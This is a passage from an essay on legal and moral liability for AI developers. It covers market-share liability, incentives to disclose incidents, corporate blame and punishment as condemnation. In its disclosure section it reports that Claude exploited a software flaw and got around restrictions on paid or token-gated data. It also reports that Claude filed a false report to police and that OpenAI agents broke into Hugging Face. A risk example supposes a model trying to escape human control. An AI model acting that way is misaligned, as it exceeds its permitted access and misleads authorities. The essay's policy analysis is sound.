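| If one lab leaves | Total risk afterwards | Its marginal risk |
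|---|---|---|
| The other four carry on as before | 0.798% | 0.198 points |
| A newcomer releases an equally dangerous system | 0.996% | 0 |
| The other four slow down, and each one's risk falls to 0.15% | 0.599% | 0.397 points |

Even if the middle row describes the sued lab's situation, as the lab will say, marginal risk is a poor measure of blame. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a victim at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter changes whether he dies, but both have plainly done wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

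The labs could be in a similar position if they all relied on the same flawed safety method. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the method will fail, and that if it does, any one of the five systems would be enough to cause the catastrophe. The expected cost is $10 billion, but each lab's marginal risk is zero because the other four would cause the disaster without it. A charge based on marginal risk would collect nothing, while charging every lab for the total would collect $50 billion, five times the expected cost.

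A lab that would be replaced if it left the industry has less reason to leave, since leaving would make nobody safer. But it is still responsible for taking precautions with its own system while it stays. Its replaceability also bears more on whether punishing it would do any good than on whether it deserves punishment. A penalty that drives out one lab achieves little if a newcomer takes its place, but one that every lab expects to pay could make them all more careful.

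Developers have a better excuse if they cannot safely slow down either alone or together. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's share prospectus that the company would not slow development on its own, and that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. Yet when several companies publicly backed a joint slowdown, AI users in Florida and California sued four of them for illegally restraining competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A developer in this position can still ask legislators to impose the same limit on everyone, and one that lobbied against such a limit would have much less of an excuse.

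In the bottom row of the table, the lab adds almost twice its own risk because its presence makes the others hurry. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability cannot cover this extra danger. He gives the example of a leading developer that publishes details of its model and training. Lagging labs catch up, and the leaders then move faster and take less care. He thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the first developer liable for what follows. So the sued lab may be paying too little for the danger it adds. A lab can also pay too much, because it gets no reduction in its charge for publishing safety research that makes its rivals' systems safer.

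### Dividing the bill by market share

Courts have dealt with a related problem in lawsuits over DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors once prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later. One of them, Judith Sindell, could not find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would pay a portion of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it had not made the pills. Under this rule, called market-share liability, a company with 20 percent of the market would owe $200,000 of a $1 million judgment.

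In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court held that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay its share of the damages even if it could prove that it had not made the pills that caused the injury. The court based liability on the risk each company had created for the public. This is close to charging companies for risk itself, although every plaintiff had a real injury.

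Under market-share liability, each of the five labs with the same flawed method would pay $2 billion, an equal share of the $10 billion, whether or not it had a near miss. None could avoid paying by arguing that the others would have caused the disaster anyway.

Sales would be a poor way to set each developer's share, though. DES pills were much alike, so a company that sold twice as many created about twice the risk. A small AI developer could have the most dangerous system in the industry, and OpenAI was still testing its models when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A court would have to estimate each lab's risk directly, and market share was supposed to make that unnecessary.

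Another problem is who could sue, because the injured people in the five-lab case know which lab hurt them and have no ordinary claim against the other four. Market-share liability was also a way to compensate people rather than punish companies, and in *Magallanes v. Superior Court* (1985) a California appeals court refused to let a DES plaintiff use it to claim punitive damages. The refusal seems right because punishing a company requires proof of what that company did. Market-share liability works better as a way for a legislature to divide an industry-wide levy.

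### Whether candour attracts punishment

Only one of the five labs ended up in court over an injury, which is another case of outcome luck. Singling out a lab is worse if it is in court because it told the truth about an incident that its rivals would have hidden.

Anthropic published a report about its own models on 9 October 2026, saying it was important to be open about what they do in testing and use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), in one case the model told a police department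 that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

The consequences came quickly. The FTC sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 October. A month later, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits included the false police report in their complaint against five developers. A rival's lawyers might reasonably conclude that publishing nothing is safer.

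But the timing does not show that the FTC was punishing candour. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, describes an investigation that was already public on 30 September, amid scrutiny of "previously undisclosed" incidents. The earlier failure to disclose may have attracted the agency's attention as much as the later disclosure did. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, writes that the White House's AI task force also responded to Anthropic's report by telling the whole industry to disclose and fix such incidents immediately.

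A large risk charge would greatly strengthen the incentive to hide incidents. Suppose a lab discovers a near miss that no outsider has noticed, with a one in five chance of exposure. Reporting it costs $10 billion for certain, while hiding it costs $2 billion on average. To make reporting less expensive than hiding, the law would have to charge labs caught hiding incidents more than $50 billion, which is everything the developer in the earlier examples owns. If labs that reported promptly paid half, or $5 billion, the charge for hiding would need to exceed only $25 billion. But a lab that always reported would then face an average charge of only $1 billion for a $2 billion risk.

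A retributivist may object to reducing the penalty for developers who confess, since confessing does not make the original release any less reckless. But hiding a danger from the public is a further wrong, so a legislature can justify the same difference in penalties by increasing the penalty for developers who conceal the danger.

American aviation law offers a model for less serious incidents. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. A similar rule for AI could spare developers the risk charge if they reported an incident promptly and had not been reckless, but they would still have to compensate anyone they hurt.

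### Suing the whole industry

The nonprofits' lawsuit of 12 November avoids much of the problem by naming Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. The nonprofits want an injunction rather than punishment. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they asked the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems independently direct or carry out research on more capable ones.

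The plaintiffs argue that the companies' conduct is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance. They say they were harmed themselves because they had to divert resources from other work (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

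If a court issued an order against all five companies, none could object that an equally guilty rival named in the suit had escaped. The order would also weaken the argument that one company's restraint is pointless, because its four largest American competitors would have to stop too. The plaintiffs would need to show that the companies' practices are unlawful and that an order is justified, but not how much punishment each company deserves.

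Google, Meta and SpaceX could still object that the order would unfairly restrain them for what their rivals' systems did, since the incidents in the complaint's opening paragraph all involved systems from OpenAI or Anthropic. The plaintiffs can answer that an injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so a court need not wait for each company to have its own accident before stopping it from doing something dangerous. That is a good answer if all five companies are running similar risks, which the plaintiffs would have to prove for each one. The proposed limit would also affect the companies unequally. If each may keep its own best system, the leader keeps its lead and the others can never catch up, even with a safer design.

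The order also would not bind developers outside the case. Weil warns that strict liability rules in one country could push AI development into others, and an American injunction could do the same. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments. These would help an injured person collect money from a foreign developer, but countries would need an agreement on development itself to stop that developer from building a more capable system.

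## Whether a corporation can deserve punishment

The nonprofits sued five companies, and most other lawsuits and bills over AI risk also target companies. Florida's case is a partial exception because it names Sam Altman as well as OpenAI (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

A company can owe compensation just as it can owe rent, and deterrence works on any company that tries to avoid costs. But a retributivist can support a $2 billion fine only if the company deserves it. If blaming a company makes no sense, the company cannot deserve a fine, however dangerous the release was.

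### How a company could have a mind of its own

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that companies can act and intend. Each has what he called an internal decision structure, made up of an organization chart and rules about which decisions count as the company's. When directors vote under those rules to release a model, the company releases it. One director may want a bonus and another to please the chief executive, but the company can have its own reason, such as winning customers, that counts as a reason under its policies.

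In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit go further and argue that a group can hold judgments that its members do not. Suppose three people at an AI developer must decide whether to release a model. They agree to hold it back if it is risky and the risk is unjustified, and otherwise to release it.

| Member | The model is risky | The risk is unjustified | We should not release |
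|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Chloe thinks the model is safe, but that its benefits are too small to justify the risk her colleagues see. Each member's views are consistent, but the majority votes contradict each other. If the committee follows its votes on the first two questions, it will hold the model back although two of its three members want to release it. If there were a third condition for holding the model back, such as that a delay would help, each member could reject a different condition, and the committee would hold the model back although all three want to release it.

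List and Pettit conclude that a group can be an agent in its own right if it keeps its judgments consistent and acts on them. Such a group is responsible for a choice if the choice matters morally, the group has the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and it controls which one it takes.

Suppose the committee follows the last column and releases the model. Ana voted against release, Ben thought the risk was worth taking, and Chloe thought there was hardly any risk. None of them knowingly accepted a risk they considered unjustified. But the committee recorded in its minutes that the model was risky and the risk unjustified, so if anyone was reckless, it was the committee.

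This may only show that the committee was confused. Pettit thinks a group agent cannot be indifferent when someone points out that its judgments conflict, which suggests a better test. If an engineer noticed the contradiction and the company released the model anyway, blaming the company would be much more natural. But Ben and Chloe would then also have less of an excuse.

One of Pettit's critics argues that committee members cannot disown a decision they helped to make, because they could have warned the board, gone to a regulator or resigned. Pettit replies that people often have good excuses, such as ignorance or pressure from above, and that if we could blame only individuals, companies could arrange their work so that everyone had an excuse. This is a good reason to hold companies responsible, but it concerns the effects of doing so, and Pettit himself defends the practice by its consequences.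 It doesn't settle whether a company deserves blame, which is what a retributivist needs to know.

### Doubts about corporate blame

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* traces this dispute to one over whether facts about individuals can explain everything that groups do. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez thinks they can. An Aalborg University thesis by Jacobsen summarizes his view as holding that an incorporated group is only a metaphor for a group of people. Velasquez argues that an act belongs to whoever intends it and carries it out with their own body, and that a company has no body apart from its people's. John Hasnas, who teaches business ethics and law at Georgetown, also holds that only people act and intend, so punishing a company means punishing people, many of them innocent.

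The fact that a company can do nothing without people does not settle whether it can deserve punishment. Pettit points out that a human mind is also made of many parts, with no single part in charge, and we still blame the whole person. But Ben and Chloe, unlike brain cells, have views of their own, and in most companies we can explain a decision well enough by describing what such people wanted and believed.

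Amy Sepinwall, of the Wharton School, argues that it is appropriate to blame only those who can feel guilt, and that a company cannot feel anything. This objection applies even if companies are agents. In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Unemotional Corporation*, she adds that a company cannot appreciate what it might be like to be wronged. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, she concludes that the corporation "cannot, and so should not, be blamed".

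Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, accepts part of this. He thinks companies can do blameworthy things but lack the capacities needed to be proper targets of angry blame. He resolves the apparent contradiction by arguing that there is more than one kind of responsibility.

Defenders of corporate blame often argue that a company can have something that works like guilt. A developer might investigate its mistake, admit it, compensate the people it hurt and change its rules, and not merely to protect its reputation. That may make criticism of the company worthwhile, but it won't satisfy a retributivist who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer, because a company does not suffer when it loses $2 billion.

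Retributivists who, like Davis, think punishment cancels an unfair advantage can more easily explain how a company could deserve punishment, since a company can gain an advantage without feeling anything. But their theory bases the fine on what the company gained rather than on the danger it created.

### When nobody knows the whole danger

In a large company, the people who know about a danger may never sit on the same committee. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, and a different group knows about each:

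- The safety staff know there is a one in five chance that the model will try to escape human control.
- The managers know that customers will give it unsupervised internet access, so an attempt would have a one in ten chance of succeeding.
- The board knows that it has closed the team responsible for emergency shutdowns, so an escape would have a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

The chance of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2 percent. But suppose each group assumes that the two chances it knows nothing about are only one in 1,000 each. The safety staff would then put the chance of catastrophe at one in five million, and the managers and the board would each put it at one in ten million.

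Velasquez and Hasnas would say that nobody here was reckless, because nobody was aware of a substantial risk. Some people may have been negligent in not asking what the others knew. Sepinwall would not blame the company either, but would look for people to blame.

A collectivist might say that the company knew everything its staff knew. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning in 1987, when it upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of its employees' knowledge. By this method, the developer knew the risk was 0.2 percent.

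List and Pettit's theory does not support that conclusion, because neither the company nor its employees ever combined the three pieces of evidence into a judgment. The better complaint is that the company had the evidence it needed but organized itself in a way that kept anyone from seeing the danger. This was negligent, and it would have been reckless if someone had warned the company about the problem and it had done nothing.

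English law once had no good way to deal with failures of this kind. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against the company failed because prosecutors could not show that any one senior person was guilty. A 2007 statute lets a British jury consider instead how senior managers organized the company's work, though only after someone has died. A legislature could apply the same test to an AI developer without requiring a death.

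### Who pays the company's fine

Even if a company deserves a fine, people bear the cost. If a developer worth $50 billion pays $2 billion, someone with $10,000 of its shares can expect to lose about $400. The company may also cut jobs or raise prices. Most of these shareholders, employees and customers had no say in the release.

The usual answer is that being harmed by someone else's punishment is different from being punished. When a court imprisons a thief, the thief's children may lose their home, but the court has not punished them. Likewise, a fine punishes the developer and not its shareholders, even though they become poorer.

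This answer works only if the company is a separate agent. If Velasquez is right, only its people can be punished, and the distinction disappears. The comparison with the thief is also imperfect, because prison would be just as unpleasant for a thief without children, whereas a company has no experience that a fine could make worse. A collectivist can reply that the fine frustrates the company's aims by leaving it less money to train its next model.

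Even if the shareholders are not being punished, making them pay may still be unfair. Supporters of corporate fines also argue that shareholders profit from the company's successes and can sell their shares or press for better safety. It therefore seems fair to take back what a company saved by skipping a precaution, such as the $500 million in the earlier example. The other $1.5 billion is harder to justify to someone whose pension fund owns a few shares and who has no influence over the company.

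Employees and customers have a stronger complaint, since a fine may harm them even though they didn't share in the profits. In 1981 the law professor John Coffee suggested making companies pay large fines in newly issued shares. The developer would give the state shares worth $2 billion, leaving the existing owners with 96 percent of the company. The shareholders would lose as much as they would from a cash fine, but the developer would keep its cash and so have less reason to cut jobs or raise prices.

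### When the owners have changed

The argument that shareholders profited is weakest when they bought their shares after the reckless release. Suppose the founders sell 40 percent of the developer for $20 billion before anyone outside the company learns what happened. When a court later imposes the $2 billion fine, the buyers lose $800 million, while the founders keep the full sale price. If the buyers had known about the fine, they would have paid only $19.2 billion, and the founders would have borne that loss.

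The distinction between punishing people and burdening them still holds in this case. Someone who marries a thief just before the trial may suffer from the sentence, but the thief deserves it no less. Likewise, the buyers bear the cost of a punishment that the company may still deserve. But they did not profit from the release and could not have prevented it, so the reasons for thinking it fair to burden the old owners do not apply to them. A general warning about AI risk in the company's prospectus would make the burden only slightly fairer, since the buyers could not learn from it that this release had been reckless.

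The company itself may no longer deserve the fine if new owners also replace the directors and rebuild its decision-making. On French's account, the company was an agent because of its decision structure. If that structure is gone, the state may be punishing a different agent with the same name. Courts generally hold a company to its liabilities after a change of ownership, with good reason, because a guilty company could otherwise escape a fine by arranging a sale. But this argument about deterrence does not show that the new company deserves the fine.

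### Punishing executives instead

Individuals can feel guilt and go to prison, so punishing executives avoids most of the doubts about corporate blame. It also spares the shareholders. But it is difficult to find an executive who is guilty enough, because in the three-group example no executive knew the danger was serious.

American law sometimes convicts executives who did not personally cause a violation. In the 1970s, food inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to the supermarket chain Acme Markets. The company's president, John Park, said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine in 1975 because he had the authority to correct the problem and had not done so.

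A similar rule could apply to a chief executive who never made the safety staff, managers and board compare what they knew. A small fine would be easy to defend, but years in prison would need proof of greater fault. Sepinwall's *Faultless Guilt* (2016) rejects the underlying principle that people deserve punishment only if they are at fault. Rejecting it would make it much easier to punish executives for what their companies do, but it would also give up the protection for blameless people that makes retributivism attractive. If a chief executive asked every reasonable question and her staff lied to her, it is hard to see what she deserves punishment for.

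A better approach would be to require a named executive to collect the evidence from each group and sign a risk assessment before release. An executive who signed without collecting the evidence would be at fault for something she did herself. The law would need to require that the signer be senior enough to stop the release, or companies might give the job to a junior manager who could take the blame.

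### Monitors and forced changes

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed penalties for any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reported that such a company could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of its business in the state. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reported that nobody had yet drafted the legislation. Uthmeier admitted that "you can't lock up a company behind bars" and said his office was examining how much OpenAI's executives had known and intended.

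His proposal is about crimes that have happened, such as the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose alleged gunman had consulted ChatGPT. But a court-ordered monitor could also help after a near miss. A monitor is an outsider who inspects a company's records, questions its staff and reports to the court. In the three-group example, a monitor who spoke to everyone could have worked out that the risk was 0.2 percent.

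A court need only find that a company needs a monitor, not that it deserves one. Florida's request for outside oversight of OpenAI relies on a similar argument. Uthmeier contends that the company is unable to regulate its own technology properly (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). If he is right, OpenAI needs outside supervision whether or not anyone is to blame.

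A court could also order a company to change how it makes decisions. It could require that safety warnings reach the board, or forbid a release while the responsible committee's minutes record the risk as unjustified. The second rule would have stopped the release that Ben and Chloe voted for. But judges know little about running an AI laboratory, and a company might follow the procedure while ignoring its purpose.

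Neither remedy deters much by itself. If a monitor costs $50 million a year for three years, a developer that saves $500 million by skipping a precaution still gains $350 million. A court could add a $2 billion fine, payable only if the monitor found that the company had failed to reform. The threat would give whoever ran the company at the time a reason to reform it, and new owners could avoid the fine by fixing the problem they had inherited.

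### If companies deserve nothing

If Sepinwall is right that no company ever deserves punishment, retributivists could not support fines on developers, including fines set by Markel's scale of blame. They could still support punishing a reckless executive. The developer would still owe compensation to people it injured, and courts could appoint monitors or forbid dangerous releases.

The deterrence case would also still hold, whether legislators call the charge a penalty or a price. It would be stronger in one respect. A developer could no longer object that $2 billion was more than it deserved, since a company that cannot deserve punishment cannot deserve a lighter one either. Sepinwall treats the capacity for emotion as a condition for both rights and responsibility, so on her view a company would have no moral right of its own against an excessive fine.

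Whether or not a corporation can deserve punishment, its shareholders, employees and customers have rights, and legislators would have to justify to them any charge on the corporation for creating a risk. This is easier if the developer pays a fee at release, because the cost then falls mainly on the owners who chose to take the risk or stood to profit from it, not on people who buy shares years later.

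## Punishment as public condemnation

Charging a developer a fee at release may make it take more care, but doesn't require anyone to say that the release was wrong. Some philosophers think the point of punishment is to say so. On their view, when a developer gambles with other people's lives, a court should punish it to condemn the gamble publicly. The gamble was wrong when the developer took it, so the court can punish the developer even if nobody was injured, and a jury doesn't have to multiply a small probability by $1 trillion.

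### Penalties and punishments

Joel Feinberg distinguished penalties from punishments in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965). A penalty, such as a parking ticket, makes an act more expensive. A punishment also expresses the community's resentment and disapproval, much as black clothes express mourning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, philosophers have since widely accepted that punishment expresses condemnation.

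Feinberg thought condemnation had several uses. If a military pilot fires on another country's plane without orders, his government can disavow the attack by punishing him. Punishing the guilty person also clears others who were under suspicion. Similarly, an American court that condemned one developer's reckless release could tell people in other countries that the United States did not endorse the risk to their lives, and make clear which developers had not been reckless.

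Jean Hampton, an American philosopher, used condemnation to explain why wrongdoers deserve punishment. She thought that a wrongdoer acts as if the victim were worth less, and that punishment denies this claim to superiority by defeating the wrongdoer. She had earlier defended punishment as moral education, a view that Dagger, in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment*, considers only part of the truth. Her later theory explains the Russian roulette case well, because the shooter treated her housemate's life as something to play with whether or not the gun fired.

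AI executives less obviously claim to be superior to the public, since they would die in a global catastrophe too. But an executive who knowingly takes such a risk without an adequate reason, unlike a developer that made an honest mistake, does claim the right to decide for everyone else, and a court could reject that claim.

Antony Duff argues that punishment should be a conversation with the offender. The court censures her as someone who can understand what she did, and the burden it imposes gives her a way to repent and apologize. This makes sense for an executive, but a company may be incapable of remorse. Publicly condemning the company can still be worthwhile, because the people it endangered and its competitors will also hear the condemnation.

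### What a court says when it awards damages

Hershovitz (2017) argues in *Treating Wrongs as Wrongs* that civil courts also send messages. A court that rules for an injured person declares that "this defendant wronged that plaintiff". He thinks this declaration matters apart from any money awarded.

In one of his examples, a Wisconsin couple named Jacque repeatedly refused to let Steenberg Homes haul a mobile home across their land, and the company's employees did it anyway, causing no damage. The sheriff issued a $30 citation, which suggested that the trespass was trivial. The Jacques sued, and a jury awarded them $1 in nominal damages, a token sum for the violation of their rights, and $100,000 in punitive damages. The state's highest court upheld the award.

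The trespass case Jacque v. Steenberg Homes is a useful precedent for condemning a developer that has hurt nobody. The jury awarded the Jacques $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages, and it did not need to estimate what might have gone wrong. But the Jacques already had a legal right to keep people off their land, whereas tort law gives people no general right against being put at risk.

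Hershovitz also recognizes that tort judgments do not usually condemn anyone. A defendant who did her best may still owe compensation, and the court then says only that she violated the plaintiff's rights. Because punitive damages do condemn, an expressive theorist should, like retributivists, want to keep the requirement of malice or recklessness, which Weil would drop.

Treating punishment as condemnation also conflicts with Weil's scheme over insurance. Hershovitz thinks a defendant takes responsibility for its mistakes by insuring against the compensation it may owe, but he notes that many jurisdictions forbid insurance against punitive damages. Condemnation loses some of its force if somebody else pays. Yet Weil wants developers to carry insurance, partly because insurers would have a reason to monitor them.

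### If the courts say nothing

Hershovitz quotes the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who argues that a past wrong with no apology, punishment or other response implies that it is acceptable to treat the victim that way. Feinberg gave an example from Texas, where the law once let a husband kill a man he caught in bed with his wife. By not punishing these killings, the state seemed to approve of them.

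The Wisconsin appeals court had a similar worry. It thought existing law barred it from awarding the Jacques punitive damages, but it warned that construction firms would take its decision as permission to go wherever they liked. If a court dismissed a case against a reckless developer because nobody was hurt, other developers might take that as permission to make dangerous releases.

But courts say nothing about most bad behaviour, and few people take this silence as approval, because nobody has asked the courts to rule on that behaviour. A court can also criticize a defendant without awarding money, as the Supreme Court did when it acknowledged that Buckley's employer had wronged him. Hieronymi's argument gives the public a reason to want some official response to a reckless release, but a regulator or prosecutor could provide that response.

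### Two billion dollars or one

If the purpose is to condemn the developer, a court could do that by publishing its findings and awarding one dollar in damages. Feinberg himself imagined a solemn public ritual that condemned a criminal so emphatically that prison would add nothing to the message.

Hershovitz replies that actions often express things better than words. A parent who will not make any sacrifices for her child is hard to believe when she says she loves the child, however often she says it. Similarly, if a court found that a developer had risked 100,000 lives but let it keep the $500 million it had saved by skipping a precaution, the court would hardly seem to mean what it said. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that the punitive award had to exceed Steenberg's profit from the trespass. The same reasoning suggests fining the developer more than $500 million.

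A fine of $1 billion would condemn the developer about as clearly as one of $2 billion, so the aim of public condemnation does not justify the larger fine. Hershovitz discusses an 1872 case in which a jury awarded $2,000 to a man whose opponent in a lawsuit had spat in his face. The judge cut the award to $1,000, and Hershovitz guesses that the judge thought this was enough because doubling it would not express much more condemnation.

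An expressive theorist can still support a heavier fine for knowingly taking a greater risk. But like a retributivist, she has no reason to make the fine proportional to the risk, or to raise it because near misses are rare.

### Condemnation when experts disagree

Public condemnation damages a developer's reputation, so a court should be confident that the developer deserves it. As with a criminal conviction, that confidence is hard to reach when experts disagree widely about the risk. A regulator setting a fee can average the experts' estimates, but a court has to decide whether the developer was reckless or behaved responsibly.

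A court may still be able to condemn something the experts do not dispute. Suppose the developer's safety staff warned that a system might escape control, and its executives released the system without reading the warning. The court could condemn them for releasing it without reading such a warning, and would not have to decide how likely the catastrophe was. This would also be more useful to other developers than a vague statement that the release was too dangerous.

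### Adler's doubts about social meaning

In *Expressive theories of law*, Matthew Adler is unpersuaded by expressive theories, which hold that the meaning of an official act itself affects whether the act is right. He does not deny that messages have effects. A utilitarian may want courts to condemn reckless developers because it will make others more careful, but that is an argument about consequences.

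The legal scholar Cass Sunstein came to share some of this doubt. As Adler recounts, Sunstein once suggested that a society might pass an antidiscrimination law for expressive reasons without knowing whether it would help anyone. He later considered the objection that emissions trading treats nature as an ordinary good with a price, but did not think it was a good one if trading saved billions of dollars and protected the environment just as well.

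The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a fee would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, while public condemnation would reduce it only to 0.15 percent. Choosing condemnation because it sends a better message would add $500 million of expected harm, equivalent to 50 deaths at $10 million each. It is hard to believe the message is worth that much.

Hershovitz has a partial answer. He thinks people's social standing depends on how others respond when someone wrongs them, so a court that upholds the Jacques' rights affects their standing as well as making a statement about them. Replying to critics, Adler said he had challenged only theories about linguistic meaning, the kind that sentences have, and had taken no position on others, so his critique does not rule out Hershovitz's view. But social standing is one good among several, and protecting it would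 not justify accepting a much greater risk of catastrophe.

### Fines that parents treated as prices

If the message matters because of its effects, a fine without condemnation could backfire. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, whom Adler quotes, argued that when society merely fines an offender, it seems to tell him that he may do what he did but "must pay for the privilege".

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, found something like this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. For four weeks in 1998, they recorded how many parents came late to collect their children. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late, while the other four had no fine. The six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, and the researchers kept counting late parents for another four.

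| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| During the fine (weeks 5–16) | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| After the fine ended (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled while the fine was in place and stayed high after it ended. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until they could pay for the extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents had feared some unspecified consequence if they were late too often, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen.

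The fine was less than 1 percent of the monthly fee, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large one might have stopped all lateness. The effect may also be fragile. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues recreated the situation in online surveys for *Is a Fine Still a Price?* Fines reduced the lateness participants expected, and participants' moral concerns did not change in the way the first explanation predicts. But people may not act as they say they would in a survey, so this does not refute the original finding.

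The Haifa study therefore has little bearing on a $2 billion charge. It is more relevant to small fines, such as California's maximum of $1 million per violation for breaking a published safety framework. A developer whose staff had felt bound by the framework might begin to treat violations as a business expense. Regulators could reduce this danger by publishing what the developer did wrong and stating clearly that paying the fine does not make the conduct acceptable.

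### Jurors who punished companies for analysing risk

Condemnation can also discourage developers from estimating danger. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes two experiments, with 489 and 206 people eligible for jury service. Participants read about a carmaker that had decided not to improve a car's electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million and prevented ten expected deaths, or $4 million per life. The victims' families had already received $800,000 in compensation. Participants then decided whether to award punitive damages and how much.

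| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and risks | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as regulators then did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer that the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar work had made cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

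The company that used the regulators' figure valued lives more highly than the one that used the compensation figure, but the median award against it was almost three times as large. Viscusi suggests that jurors took the $3 million as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. The analysis led jurors to punish the company more severely but did not make them more likely to punish it.

In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar accused the 2002 book that collected this and similar research of "overreaching", and people answering a survey may well behave differently from jurors who sit through a trial. But real juries have also reacted angrily to such calculations. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors (GM) over burns from a fuel-tank fire. A GM memo had put the benefit of preventing such fires at about $2.40 per car, while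 the plaintiffs said a safer design would have cost $8.59. One juror complained that people were "just like numbers" to the company. The jury had reason to object, since GM had valued each life at only about $200,000. Viscusi calculates that the benefit would have been $77 per car if GM had used the $7 million per life that economists then considered reasonable.

Viscusi thinks carmakers stopped analysing risks because of such verdicts. He found no recent studies of this kind at GM, although companies could have other reasons for not doing them. An AI developer might also stop estimating risks if a jury condemned it for writing down that a release carried a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe. Its competitors could avoid creating such evidence by never making an estimate.

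Viscusi proposes protecting companies that use the government's method to analyze precautions. If an analysis showed that a precaution was not worth its cost, the company could use it in court, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. A similar rule for AI should not protect a developer that skipped a $500 million precaution after its own analysis showed that the precaution would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. A legislature could also require every developer to make an estimate and instruct jurors to condemn those that refused. Viscusi's last scenario suggests that jurors can become less hostile when someone explains what the analysis is for.

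### Cheaper forms of censure

A declaration is a court's statement that a party has violated the law or someone's rights, with no order to pay. In 1975 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated the rights of a prisoner named Golder by refusing to let him consult a lawyer, and held that this finding was sufficient remedy. American federal courts generally will not issue a declaration about conduct that is over, so a state legislature would probably have to authorize declarations about past releases of AI models.

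A nominal award expresses condemnation less clearly. The Jacques' single dollar confirmed that Steenberg had violated their rights, but without the $100,000 in punitive damages, few people would have thought the court was angry. Negligence law does not allow even a nominal award unless someone has suffered harm, so a legislature would have to change that rule too. Private settlements are even worse as public censure because, as Hershovitz notes, they are often confidential.

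A published inquiry can explain what was wrong in much more detail than a punishment can. After the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, the official inquiry criticized the whole company, even though the manslaughter prosecution later failed. GM commissioned a 315-page report on ignition-switch defects that caused at least 13 deaths. The report described the "GM nod", in which managers at safety meetings agreed that something should be done, knowing that nobody would do it. The public could learn more about what was wrong at GM from this report than from the $35 million fine the company paid for failing to report the defect.

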